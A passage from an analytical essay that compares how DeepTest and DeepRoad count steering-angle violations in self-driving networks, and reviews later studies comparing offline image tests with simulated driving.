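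DeepRoad's bound is fixed, so a less accurate network is not allowed larger changes in its predictions. Of the two invented networks discussed earlier, one had errors exactly three times the other's, and both had two violations under DeepTest's rule. Fog changes the more accurate network's predictions by 8, 9, 2 and 2 degrees and the other's by 24, 27, 6 and 6. With a bound of 10 degrees, DeepRoad would report no violations for the more accurate network and two for the other.

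A low count doesn't show that a network steers well. Rwightman has the fewest violations of DeepRoad's three networks, yet it placed below the other two in the Udacity challenge. The counts can be used to compare how robust networks are, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, but only in the narrow sense of how much the added weather changes each network's output.

### Five images under both rules

Suppose a network has an RMSE of 5 degrees and the tester sets λ to 4. DeepTest's half-width is then 10 degrees, the same as DeepRoad's tightest bound, so the rules can disagree only because they compare different things. These are five invented images, with angles in degrees and left turns positive:

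| Case | Label | Original prediction | Altered prediction | Altered prediction's distance from label | Change in prediction | DeepTest | DeepRoad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow throws the network off | 0 | 1 | 14 | 14 | 13 | Violation | Violation |
| Both predictions equally wrong | 15 | 2 | 2 | 13 | 0 | Violation | Accepted |
| Prediction moves toward the label | 15 | 2 | 14 | 1 | 12 | Accepted | Violation |
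| Prediction crosses the label | 0 | −6 | 7 | 7 | 13 | Accepted | Violation |
| Two smaller errors add up | 0 | 6 | 13 | 13 | 7 | Violation | Accepted |

In the second case the road bends left and the network steers almost straight ahead, with or without snow. DeepRoad accepts this because the snow made no difference, although the car would leave the road either way. In the third case the network misses the bend in sunshine and takes it almost perfectly in snow, and DeepRoad reports a violation even though the steering improved.

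A DeepRoad violation still proves that the network missed the correct angle by more than half the bound on at least one of the two images, as long as the weather leaves that angle unchanged. For example, if the two predictions differ by 12 degrees, at least one must be off by at least 6. The violation doesn't show which one, and the worse prediction may be the one for the sunny image.

The rules disagree less often for an accurate network, because the change in the prediction and the altered prediction's distance from the label can differ by no more than the original error. If the network was within 2 degrees of the label in sunshine and both rules allow 10 degrees, they can disagree only when the prediction changes by between 8 and 12 degrees. For most images, then, the width of the tolerance matters more than whether it is measured from the label or from the original prediction.

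### The counts from 10 to 40 degrees

Zhang and colleagues report these counts. The totals are sums of their columns.

| Weather | Network | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
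| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |
| Both | All three | 23,453 | 19,368 | 17,922 | 16,256 |
| Both | Without Autumn | 6,539 | 2,487 | 1,255 | 738 |

Making DeepRoad's bound four times as wide, from 10 to 40 degrees, removes only 31 percent of all violations, but 89 percent of those from the two networks other than Autumn. The overall drop is smaller because Autumn supplies 72 percent of the total at 10 degrees and 95 percent at 40. DeepTest's total falls by 91 percent when λ goes from 1 to 10, which makes its band about three times as wide. Apart from Autumn, then, the counts under DeepRoad's fixed bound depend on the tester's choice about as much as those under DeepTest's multiplier.

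The paper's claim to have found thousands of inconsistent behaviors is true at every bound if Autumn's results are sound. Without those results, the claim is true by a wide margin only at 10 and 20 degrees.

Rwightman has fewer violations than Chauffeur in both kinds of weather at every bound, but the size of the gap depends on the bound. In rain, Rwightman has 656 violations at 10 degrees and Chauffeur has 710. Chauffeur has nearly twice as many as Rwightman at 20 degrees and four times as many at 30 degrees, and Rwightman has none at 40 degrees. Of Rwightman's violations in rain, 86 percent are between 10 and 20 degrees.

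The bound also affects which weather looks harder. Rwightman has almost twice as many violations in rain as in snow at 10 degrees, but more in snow at the other three bounds.

Even that comparison assumes that the team tested the same number of rainy and snowy images. Zhang and colleagues list two sunny test recordings, of 15,212 and 5,614 frames, without saying which frames each count covers. Autumn's 11,635 snow violations can't all come from the shorter recording, but the rain violations could. If the team added snow only to the longer recording and rain only to the shorter one, Rwightman would have a higher violation rate in rain than in snow at 20 degrees (1.6 against 0.8 percent) and at 30 degrees, even though its rain counts are lower.

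The same uncertainty affects Autumn. Its 5,279 rain violations would be 94 percent of the shorter recording, or 25 percent of both recordings together.

### Why does Autumn's rain count never change?

Autumn's rain count is identical at all four bounds, so every rainy image changed its prediction by either at most 10 degrees or more than 40. In contrast, 90 percent of Chauffeur's rain violations at the 10-degree bound are changes of 40 degrees or less. Autumn's snow count falls as the bound rises, but 88 percent of its snow violations are also changes of more than 40 degrees.

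Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because, unlike Chauffeur, it is purely convolutional and doesn't use driving history. This could explain a high count, but a network without memory should still produce deviations of many sizes as the scene changes. Epoch, the single convolutional network in DeepTest, has no memory either, and it had the fewest violations in fog of the three networks tested there, though DeepTest used a wider band and different images.

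Autumn also isn't entirely without history. Its input, the apparent motion between frames (called optical flow), takes at least two frames to compute.

That input suggests another explanation, though it is an inference that Zhang and colleagues did not test. On a real road, the scenery moves through the picture in a regular pattern set by the car's speed and direction. DeepRoad's generator converts each frame separately, so a patch of snow or water may not stay in the same place on the road from one frame to the next. If a patch vanishes and reappears, the flow calculation will register movement that never happened. Autumn would then be steering by a pattern of motion unlike those in its training data.

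Generators of this kind are known to produce flickering video. *Learning Blind Video Temporal Consistency* (2018) applied several image-processing methods to video one frame at a time, including CycleGAN, which, like UNIT, learns to convert images without matched pairs. The converted videos flickered in most of the tests, and the paper describes flicker as inevitable when the conversion adds new texture. Adding snow to a road adds such texture. *WAIT* (2023) also finds that methods that work well on single images fail to keep a converted video consistent over time.

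Autumn's results in a driving simulator fit this explanation. A simulator draws every frame from the same three-dimensional scene, so objects move consistently even if they look artificial. Ul Haq and colleagues matched stretches of real sunny video with simulated video that required similar steering. Autumn's average error differed between the real and simulated video by less than 0.1, on the scale of the labels, in 95.6 percent of the pairs, compared with 66.3 percent for Chauffeur. Ul Haq and colleagues suggest that Chauffeur had overfitted to the texture of real images, while Autumn's preprocessing protected it from doing the same.

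In their earlier paper, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, the same group ran both networks on 50 random simulated scenarios, with rain, snow and fog among the possible conditions. Each network kept its average error below 0.1 in 26 of them, whereas in DeepRoad at 10 degrees, Autumn has more than twice as many violations as Chauffeur in snow and more than seven times as many in rain. This comparison is only rough, because the earlier paper doesn't separate its results by weather.

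Real rain may also disturb optical flow, so some of Autumn's problems could still be genuine. *Optical Flow based Visual Potential Field for Autonomous Driving* (2020) tested a different flow-based controller in a simulator and found that reflections on a wet road disrupted its obstacle map and made the car's path jerkier.

Neither real rain nor flicker fully explains why the count is exactly the same at all four bounds. Both should vary in strength, so among thousands of images at least a few should change the prediction by 15 or 30 degrees. Broken flow might push the network's output to an extreme value almost every time. A programming error or a copying error in the table could also produce the same number four times. The number appears without discussion in both versions of the paper.

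A tester could check whether the generator causes the large steering changes by using it to rebuild sunny frames as sunny frames. UNIT is already trained to encode a picture and rebuild it in its original weather, so this would need no new network. If Autumn's predictions also changed by more than 40 degrees on the rebuilt frames, rain or snow could not have caused those changes.

In each study, the network with by far the most violations (Rambo in DeepTest, Autumn in DeepRoad) bases its steering on changes between frames. DeepRoad's individual images look better than DeepTest's, but Zhang and colleagues' objection to unrealistic images may apply to their own images when viewed in sequence, and so to at least 72 percent of the violations DeepRoad counts.

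### Can two steering angles differ by 40 degrees?

A bound of 40 degrees makes little sense on the scale DeepTest describes, where steering angles stop at 25 degrees to either side. If a network predicts straight ahead in sunshine, snow can change its prediction by at most 25 degrees, so that image could not be a violation at 30 or 40 degrees. For the two predictions to differ by more than 40 degrees, the network would have to steer more than 15 degrees in opposite directions in sunshine and snow. DeepRoad reports more than 10,000 violations at that bound for Autumn alone, from recordings it describes as highway driving.

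DeepRoad's degrees are more likely to be on a different scale, since Chauffeur also exceeds 40 degrees on 724 images. The other possibility is that the networks made errors large enough to output angles beyond any in their training data. The labels are probably steering-wheel angles in radians. *Controlling Steering Angle for Cooperative Self-driving Vehicles* (Valiente, Zaman and colleagues, 2019) treats them that way and plots those between −1 and 1 radian, or about 57 degrees to either side. On this scale, a change of more than 40 degrees is possible even on a straight road.

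With a steering ratio of 15 to 1, turning the steering wheel by 10 degrees turns the front wheels by only 0.7 degrees, and turning it by 40 degrees turns them by 2.7. If a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres were driving straight at 54 kilometres an hour, a 10-degree error at the steering wheel lasting one second would move it about half a metre to the side, which usually leaves it in its lane. A 40-degree error would move it almost 2 metres, across the lane line. By this rough estimate, DeepRoad's four bounds, from 10 to 40 degrees, cover a sensible range, with the lowest close to harmless and the highest clearly dangerous.

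The estimate depends on the error lasting a full second, which is 20 frames of the Udacity video. An error of 10 degrees on a single frame would move the car sideways by about a millimetre. DeepRoad counts violations without reporting how many were consecutive, so 20 isolated errors count the same as 20 consecutive ones.

Zhang and colleagues make no such calculation and don't explain why they chose bounds of 10, 20, 30 and 40. They don't say in either version of the paper how large a steering change is still safe, or which bound is closest to that limit. Unlike Tian and colleagues in DeepTest, they also don't report checking by hand whether the violations were dangerous. They do report counts for all four bounds, so readers can see how much the counts depend on the choice.

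DeepRoad doesn't explain how the team converted the networks' outputs to degrees. If they multiplied by 25, as DeepTest describes, a reported difference of 10 degrees is 0.4 in the labels' units. If those units are radians, that is about 23 degrees at the steering wheel, and the 40-degree bound is about 92 degrees.

Even if they converted radians correctly, it is hard to say whether DeepRoad was stricter than DeepTest with Chauffeur, the one network that both teams tested. The answer depends on whether DeepTest used Chauffeur's published error of 0.06 as an RMSE or as an MSE:

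| DeepRoad's bound | Equivalent λ if 0.06 is an RMSE | Equivalent λ if 0.06 is an MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 20° | 34 | 2.0 |
| 30° | 76 | 4.6 |
| 40° | 135 | 8.1 |

If 0.06 is an RMSE, all four of DeepRoad's bounds are more lenient than DeepTest's main setting of λ = 5. If DeepTest used it as an MSE, three of the four are stricter.

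## What did later studies find when they repeated, reused or checked these tests?

Later studies reused DeepTest's multiplier and DeepRoad's 10-degree bound without showing that either was the right size. Other researchers let steering networks drive in simulators and compared the driving with the networks' errors on stored images. Networks with a large average error on stored images usually drove badly, but networks with small errors often left their lanes too.

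### DeepTest's multiplier in a verification tool

In *SDLV*, Wu, Lv and colleagues (2021) used DeepTest's band in a different kind of test. Their tool takes one image at a time and searches for a small change that makes the network steer wrongly. If it covers the region around the image without finding one, it reports that the network is safe for that image. They adapted the method from a tool that looks for changes of category in classifiers. Steering angles have no categories, so the researchers had to define when two angles count as the same.

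Their definition has three conditions. They call the first two slack relationships:

|label − prediction| ≤ μ × RMSE

|label − prediction| ≤ 0.04 × ξ

The prediction is for the altered image, and the RMSE is the network's error on unaltered images. Squaring both sides of the first condition gives DeepTest's Equation 2, with μ² in place of λ. The second condition sets a fixed limit. Since 0.04 is 1/25, ξ is in degrees if the labels are angles divided by 25, as DeepTest describes. The third condition requires the altered image to activate the same share of the network's neurons as the original.

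Wu and colleagues set both μ² and ξ to 5 and call these the optimal values from DeepTest's experiments. DeepTest doesn't report an optimal λ and has no equivalent of ξ for single images. Elsewhere, Wu and colleagues write that a change of more than 6 degrees is likely to cause an accident, but they don't cite a source or specify a speed.

The study reports results at several settings. With μ² and ξ both at 4, the search found unsafe steering for 63 of 100 images. With both at 6, it found 42 among the same images. The count fell by a third, whereas DeepTest's count for simple transformations falls by about four fifths between λ = 4 and λ = 6. A search's count should depend less on the width of the band, because the search can keep changing the image until the deviation is large enough.

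On another 100 images, Wu and colleagues applied the conditions separately, with μ² and ξ at 5:

| Conditions applied | Images with unsafe steering |
|---|---|
| DeepTest's band | 43 |
| Fixed limit of 5 degrees | 47 |
| Band and fixed limit | 51 |
| Same share of active neurons | 29 |
| All three | 52 |

The fixed limit produced more failures than the band, so it was probably the narrower of the two. Both restrict the distance from the label, so an image that breaks either one must break the narrower one. Applying both should therefore give 47 failures, which makes the third row odd. The difference may be partly due to chance in the search or in the review, where three experts all had to agree before an image counted.

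The neuron condition is hard to justify as a test of steering because an image can fail it without any change in the steering angle. Wu and colleagues base the condition on a correlation of −0.25 between the share of active neurons and the steering angle, which is too weak to show that a change in one means a change in the other. Toohey, Raunak and Binkley (2021) also studied neuron coverage alongside a driving network's output, using test images made with realistic transformations.

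Wu and colleagues also ran DeepTest's guided search on the same 100 images, with λ set to 5, and it found failures for 19. The fairest comparison is with the 43 images for which SDLV found failures using the band alone, because the higher totals include failures that don't count under DeepTest's rule. Wu and colleagues used a network of NVIDIA's design trained on different recordings, so the result is not a check on the counts that Tian and colleagues published.

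### DeepRoad's 10 degrees on another scale

*A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) lets testers write their own rules in English. One rule is that removing the lane lines from the road should not change the steering angle. To apply the rule, the tool edits the image and compares the network's predictions before and after the edit. Like DeepRoad, it does not use the label.

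The team allowed a steering difference of 1.39 degrees, which they converted from DeepRoad's smallest bound, 10 degrees. They took that bound to be on a steering-wheel scale from −180 to 180 degrees. Their own networks predicted front-wheel angles from −25 to 25 degrees, so they divided 10 by 7.2 (180/25).

That conversion doesn't match the rest of their paper, where they used a steering ratio of 14.4 to 1 to turn recorded steering-wheel angles into front-wheel angles. At that ratio, 10 degrees at the steering wheel is 0.69 degrees at the front wheels, half the bound they used. Their bound of 1.39 degrees corresponds to 20 degrees at the steering wheel, so on their own reading of DeepRoad, they applied its second bound instead of its first.

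Even so, the bound is narrow for these networks. Deng and colleagues trained three of them on A2D2, a public set of driving recordings, and their average absolute errors on the test images were between 2.65 and 2.73 degrees. The RMSE can't be smaller than the average absolute error, so DeepTest's half-width at λ = 5 would be at least 5.9 degrees, more than four times as wide as this bound.

The team also reports violation rates at six settings. These are the rates for VGG16, an image classifier that they adapted for steering:

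| Setting | Lane lines removed | Buildings replaced with trees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.9% | 67.9% |
| 10 | 16.0% | 42.4% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 25.8% |
| 30 | 1.7% | 14.9% |
| 40 | 0.4% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 5.5% |

Deng and colleagues label the settings as percentages, but the violation rates at 10 are identical to those they give for 1.39 degrees, for all three networks and both rules. The settings are therefore probably DeepRoad's degree bounds, extended to 50 and converted in the same way. Doubling the bound removes 70 percent of VGG16's lane-line violations, although Deng and colleagues write that a larger bound hardly changes the results. This is true of the other two networks, which have almost no violations at any setting.

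The other two networks have too few violations at the setting of 0 for a true tolerance of zero, which should have produced violations on almost every image. Epoch, a version of the network that DeepTest also used, has none when the lane lines disappear, and ResNet101 has a rate of 0.2 percent, or one image. Either the setting included some allowance, or these networks hardly responded to the image, in which case their low violation rates don't show that they steer well. The error of a network that always steers straight ahead would be a useful comparison, but the paper doesn't give it.

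Violation rates for speed rules depend even more on the threshold the tester chooses. One rule requires the car to slow down when a pedestrian appears at the roadside. ResNet101 breaks this rule on 12.8 percent of images if any reduction in speed is enough, and on 88.9 percent if the reduction must be at least 10 percent.

### Both kinds of rain under one tolerance

DeepTest's and DeepRoad's published counts are hard to compare because the tools used different networks, images and tolerances. Deng and colleagues removed most of these differences by applying both tools' methods for making rain, along with a newer generator called UGATIT, to the same 942 images and using their own bound of 1.39 degrees throughout. They couldn't find the code for either tool's method, so they rebuilt both, using image filters for DeepTest and a generative network for DeepRoad.

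| Source of the rain | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters, as in DeepTest | 2 (0.2%) | 501 (53%) | 0 |
| Generator, as in DeepRoad | 11 (1.2%) | 541 (57%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| UGATIT | 20 (2.1%) | 546 (58%) | 2 (0.2%) |

The choice of network affected the violation rate far more than the source of the rain did. Replacing the filters with DeepRoad's generator raised VGG16's violation rate by only four percentage points, while replacing VGG16 with ResNet101 reduced it to almost zero. DeepTest's crude rain caused slightly fewer violations here than the generated rain, although Zhang and colleagues had objected that the crude rain might cause false failures.

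VGG16 accounts for at least 96 percent of the violations in every row, much as Rambo accounted for nearly all of them in DeepTest and Autumn did in DeepRoad. Flicker between frames might explain Autumn's results, but it can't explain VGG16's, because VGG16 steers from single frames. Accuracy can't explain them either, since the three networks have almost the same average error. The total number of violations in any such test may therefore depend more on which networks the testers included than on rain or fog.

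Deng and colleagues also asked 64 people recruited online to judge VGG16's predictions. The raters saw pairs of images and scored the new prediction from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). Violations should have scored low if they were real errors, but the median score for violations of the lane-line rule was 6. Among the steering rules, only the ratings for the rule about buildings and trees gave the tool some support, with an average of 4 for violations and 4.8 for accepted predictions.

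Across all the rules, violations scored higher on average than accepted predictions. The paper concludes that raters saw the violations as likely errors, but its scale implies the opposite. Only 7 percent of the lane-line cases were violations, so the sample was too small to be conclusive. Still, it provides no evidence that 1.39 degrees separates safe from unsafe steering.

### Does a large error on stored images predict bad driving?

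A tolerance on the steering angle is useful only if exceeding it is related to driving badly. Codevilla and colleagues tested whether average steering error is related to driving quality. Their 45 networks differed in design, training method and amount of training data, which ranged from 12 minutes of driving to 80 hours. At several stages of training, each network attempted 25 trips through a simulated town with other traffic. The study measured steering errors on stored images, using correct angles supplied by an automatic driver that knew the map and the position of every vehicle.

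The table shows how closely several error measures followed the share of trips completed, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. All values are for the better half of the networks, tested in a town they had not trained in.

| Error measure on stored images | Strength of correlation |
|---|---|
| MSE, forward camera | 0.39 |
| MSE, forward camera, with disturbances added to the driving | 0.54 |
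| MSE, forward camera and two side cameras | 0.77 |
| Average absolute error, forward camera | 0.61 |
| Absolute error weighted by speed, forward camera | 0.57 |
| Error added up over 64 frames, forward camera | 0.61 |
| Wrong choice of left, straight or right, forward camera | 0.65 |

The first row gives the measure that DeepTest's band uses. Leaving out the worse half of the networks probably lowers all the correlations, since very bad networks tend to have large errors and also drive badly. But a tester choosing between reasonably good networks is also comparing networks within that narrow range of quality.

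The error can be misleading in individual comparisons. Increasing the training data from 12 minutes to an hour cut one design's MSE from 0.0086 to 0.0025, but the share of trips it completed in the familiar town stayed at 44 percent. Increasing the data from 5 hours to 25 raised the MSE slightly, from 0.0005 to 0.0007, but the share of completed trips rose from 60 to 76 percent. That increase is only four trips out of 25, so chance may explain part of it.

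Changing the images improved the match more than changing the formula did. The side cameras pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, so they recorded views a car might have after turning off course. A network has to steer back on course from such a view, and images from a well-driven car rarely test this ability.

DeepTest's shifted and rotated images look somewhat like these side views. But DeepTest keeps the original steering label for each image, so when a network correctly steers back toward the lane, its output differs from the label, and a large enough correction counts as a violation. DeepTest might predict driving better if it corrected the labels for the new position.

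### Failures that stored images missed

Ul Haq and colleagues made a similar comparison using networks that included Autumn and Chauffeur. They had each network steer through randomly generated scenarios with different roads and weather in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. For the offline test, the simulator's autopilot drove the same scenario, and the network predicted a steering angle for each recorded image without controlling the car.

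A network passed the offline test if its average error was below 0.1, which the team interprets as 2.5 degrees. It passed the online test if the car stayed within about a metre of the center of its lane. The first study, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, used 50 scenarios. The second used 90 and added Komanda, the winner of the Udacity challenge.

| Network and number of scenarios | Passed both | Passed only offline | Passed only online | Failed both |
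|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, 50 | 4 | 22 | 0 | 24 |
| Chauffeur, 50 | 9 | 17 | 0 | 24 |
| Autumn, 90 | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur, 90 | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda, 90 | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

In the larger study, the two tests disagreed in 46 percent of scenarios for Autumn, 63 percent for Chauffeur and 60 percent for Komanda. In all but two of these disagreements, the offline test passed but the car strayed too far. This happened in 150 of the 224 runs in which a car strayed too far, or 67 percent. In the other two, the offline test failed but the car stayed within its limit. Both cases were close to the limits of both tests, and the team found that the road in each was too short for the car to drift any further.

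An offline failure added little as a warning of online failure, because the networks drove so badly online that almost any warning would have been right most of the time. They failed online in 74 of the 76 runs that they had failed offline, but also in 77 percent of the runs that they had passed offline. The size of the disagreement between offline and online results depends on the scenarios. For Chauffeur, it rose from 34 percent in the first study to 63 percent in the second, although both used the same limits.

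The offline limit is looser than Ul Haq and colleagues intended. They wanted the steering error that would take a car one metre off course in 2.7 seconds at 30 kilometres an hour, a distance of 22.5 metres. Their 2.5 degrees is the angle of a straight line that drifts one metre over that distance, but a steering error makes the car follow a curve, so it drifts faster and faster. With a wheelbase of 2.8 metres, front wheels at 2.5 degrees would take the car almost 4 metres to the side. The error that gives one metre is about 0.6 degrees. A stricter limit would have caught more of the failures but also raised more false alarms.

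Ul Haq and colleagues note that a limit of 0.05 would change the numbers but not their conclusion. They don't report the counts at that limit.

The uncertain unit of the Udacity labels may also have affected the driving. The team followed DeepTest in treating an output of 1 as 25 degrees. If the labels are steering-wheel angles in radians, an output of 1 means only about 3.8 degrees at the front wheels, with a steering ratio of 15 to 1. A simulated car that turned its front wheels by 25 degrees would then have steered more than six times too sharply. This could explain some of the online failures, and the oversteering would not show up in the same way offline.

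### How small errors add up

Ul Haq and colleagues report one run in which the steering error was below 1 degree on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the center of its lane. They explain that the small errors accumulated. Codevilla and colleagues describe the same mechanism, in which random errors to the left and right make a car wobble around its path, while a steady error to one side eventually causes a crash.

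A rough calculation shows how strong the effect can be. It assumes a car travelling at 54 kilometres an hour, with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres, a steering ratio of 15 to 1 and a camera recording 20 frames a second. The network either swerves briefly and then steers back by the same amount, or steers slightly to the left for the whole five seconds.

| | Brief swerve | Steady error |
|---|---|---|
| Error at the steering wheel | 12° left for a quarter of a second, then 12° right for a quarter of a second | 1° left for five seconds |
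| Frames over DeepRoad's 10-degree bound | 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| RMSE over five seconds | 3.8° | 1° |
| Final distance from the correct path | 7 cm | 1.2 m |

If snow or rain caused the harmless swerve, DeepRoad would report ten violations for it, but none for the error that takes the car toward the next lane. DeepTest's band could give the same wrong results, since it also checks each image separately and ignores the direction of the error.

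The calculation assumes that the network doesn't react to the car's new position. In a moving car, the next image would show the lane line getting closer, and a good network would steer back. A steady error on stored images can therefore be harmless or dangerous, depending on whether the network would correct it on the road. Frames recorded from a car that stays on course can't show whether it would.

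This may be why adding errors up over 64 frames, or 6.4 seconds, did not help in Codevilla and colleagues' experiment. Errors to the left and right cancel in the sum, so it should have picked out networks that drift to one side. But its correlation with completed trips was 0.61, the same as for the plain absolute error.

### A replication that found more agreement

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, repeated the first of the two studies by Ul Haq and colleagues. They compared offline and online failures again because they thought the original design made the two look more different than they are. They did not repeat DeepTest or DeepRoad, so their results don't show whether either tool's error counts were right.

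One of their objections is that averaging the error over a whole scenario can hide a large error that lasts only a few seconds, as when a car drives well for most of the scenario and then fails on one bend. Stocco and colleagues instead measured the error over the images just before the car failed.

Stocco and colleagues also objected to the labels. In the original study, the autopilot and the network drove the same road but followed different paths. Once the network drifted, its camera recorded views that the autopilot never had, so the autopilot's steering angles were no longer a fair standard. Stocco and colleagues instead gave each image from the network's drive the label of the most similar image in the training data.

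With these changes, few real failures occurred without a large offline error beforehand, and few large offline errors occurred without a failure. In most sequences that ended in a failure, the offline errors visibly accumulated. These results held both in a simulator and with a small radio-controlled car.

Their results contradict the claim that offline testing can't reveal accumulating errors, but they don't show that a recording of a human driver would have revealed the failures. The images were recorded while the network was driving, and a tester can only select the seconds before a failure after the car has failed. DeepTest and DeepRoad used recordings in which a person kept the car on the road, so they are closer to the original design by Ul Haq and colleagues.

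The two results are compatible if the source of the images matters most. Errors on images from a well-driven car are a weaker guide to how a network drives than errors on images from the network's own path. Codevilla and colleagues' experiment also suggests this, since adding side-camera views from off the ideal course improved the match between errors and driving.

Stocco and colleagues also checked whether simulated images can stand in for real ones. Ul Haq and colleagues had paired real and simulated drives by steering angle, so the two images in a pair could look quite different. In one pair, the real road had a double yellow line on the left and the simulated road had a broken white one. Stocco and colleagues used a neural network to make the simulated images look more like real ones. In many cases, the errors on the two kinds of image then became statistically indistinguishable. This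 supports using a simulator to check violations first found on photographs.

### Judging the driving instead of the angle

In *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing* (2021), Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella criticize using the same limit on steering error for every image. They argue that such a limit ignores what the car is doing and so is a poor measure of how well it drives. DeepRoad's bound is such a limit, and so is DeepTest's band for any one network.

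To find something better, they looked at how researchers judge human drivers, for example when testing the effects of tiredness or phone calls. They read 238 papers in full and collected 126 measures of driving quality. Among the most common were how much the car's speed and lane position vary. Others include how often the driver reverses steering direction and how close the car comes to the vehicle ahead.

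They then showed 63 people videos of neural networks driving in Udacity's simulator and had them rate the driving on a five-point scale. They kept the 26 measures that best matched the ratings and used a solver to choose combinations of measures and limits that would minimize false and missed alarms.

To test these combinations, the team deliberately made faulty versions of driving networks. Combinations of two to seven measures detected between 73 and 100 percent of the faulty networks, with false alarm rates between 0 and 7 percent. These rates may not carry over to real cars, because the faults were artificial and the driving was simulated. But the team chose its limits by counting both missed faults and false alarms, which neither DeepTest nor DeepRoad did.

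Most of these measures need a moving car. A stored photograph can't show how far a car would drift from the center of its lane. But a tester could calculate the steering measures from a network's predictions on a recorded drive. For example, if adding snow made the predicted angle switch between left and right several times a second, the number of reversals would rise. DeepRoad's count doesn't distinguish those frames from a steady pull to one side.

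### Cheap tests as a first filter

People usually defend offline tests by saying they are quick, so they can find obvious faults before anyone spends time on simulation. Ul Haq and colleagues needed up to 20 or 30 minutes for each simulated scenario and about 350 hours for their study of more than 700 scenarios. Deng and colleagues made a set of 942 rainy images in 70 to 131 seconds, depending on the method, and running the networks on an altered set took a few seconds more.

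The studies give this defense some support when a tester uses large offline errors to reject a network or send it back for more work. But they don't support skipping the driving test when the errors are small, because most runs that passed offline in the larger study by Ul Haq and colleagues failed online.

Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions in which an offline test would be enough. They used a learning algorithm to find rules that predicted, from the road, weather and surroundings, whether the two tests would agree. The best rule for predicting agreement, which applied to Chauffeur on straight roads beside pavement, was right only 71 percent of the time. The rules differed between networks. On curved roads, the tests disagreed about 95 percent of the time for Autumn but agreed slightly more often than not for Chauffeur. A tester would therefore have to run many simulations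 of a new network to find out when offline tests were enough.

All of these comparisons measured a network's error against a label, whereas DeepTest and DeepRoad report how often fog or snow moved a prediction past a limit. The closest evidence on that question comes from the driving monitor by Ayerdi and colleagues, which alters camera images in simple ways, such as blurring, adding noise, lowering the brightness and mirroring. The team tested whether a large mismatch between the predictions warns that a vehicle is about to leave its track.

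The researchers used a small rover that followed colored tape around a room, and recordings from a driving simulator. Some failures had outside causes, such as fog, image noise or an obstacle, and others came from networks that the researchers had deliberately trained badly. With the rover, the monitor detected up to 65 percent of the outside problems and all of the faulty networks. In the simulator, it detected up to 54 percent of the outside problems and up to 88 percent of the faulty networks. Changes in prediction like those DeepRoad counts can therefore help reveal failures, at least for a slow rover and a simulated car.

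Their monitor decides whether to raise an alarm by combining the differences from several recent frames, giving less weight to older ones, so a single frame over the limit has little effect. DeepRoad's test images come from continuous recordings, so its counts could also take duration into account. A tester could count only changes that last half a second or more, or report how long each run of violations lasts. The same would be possible with DeepTest's simple transformations if the tester applied one setting to a whole stretch of video.
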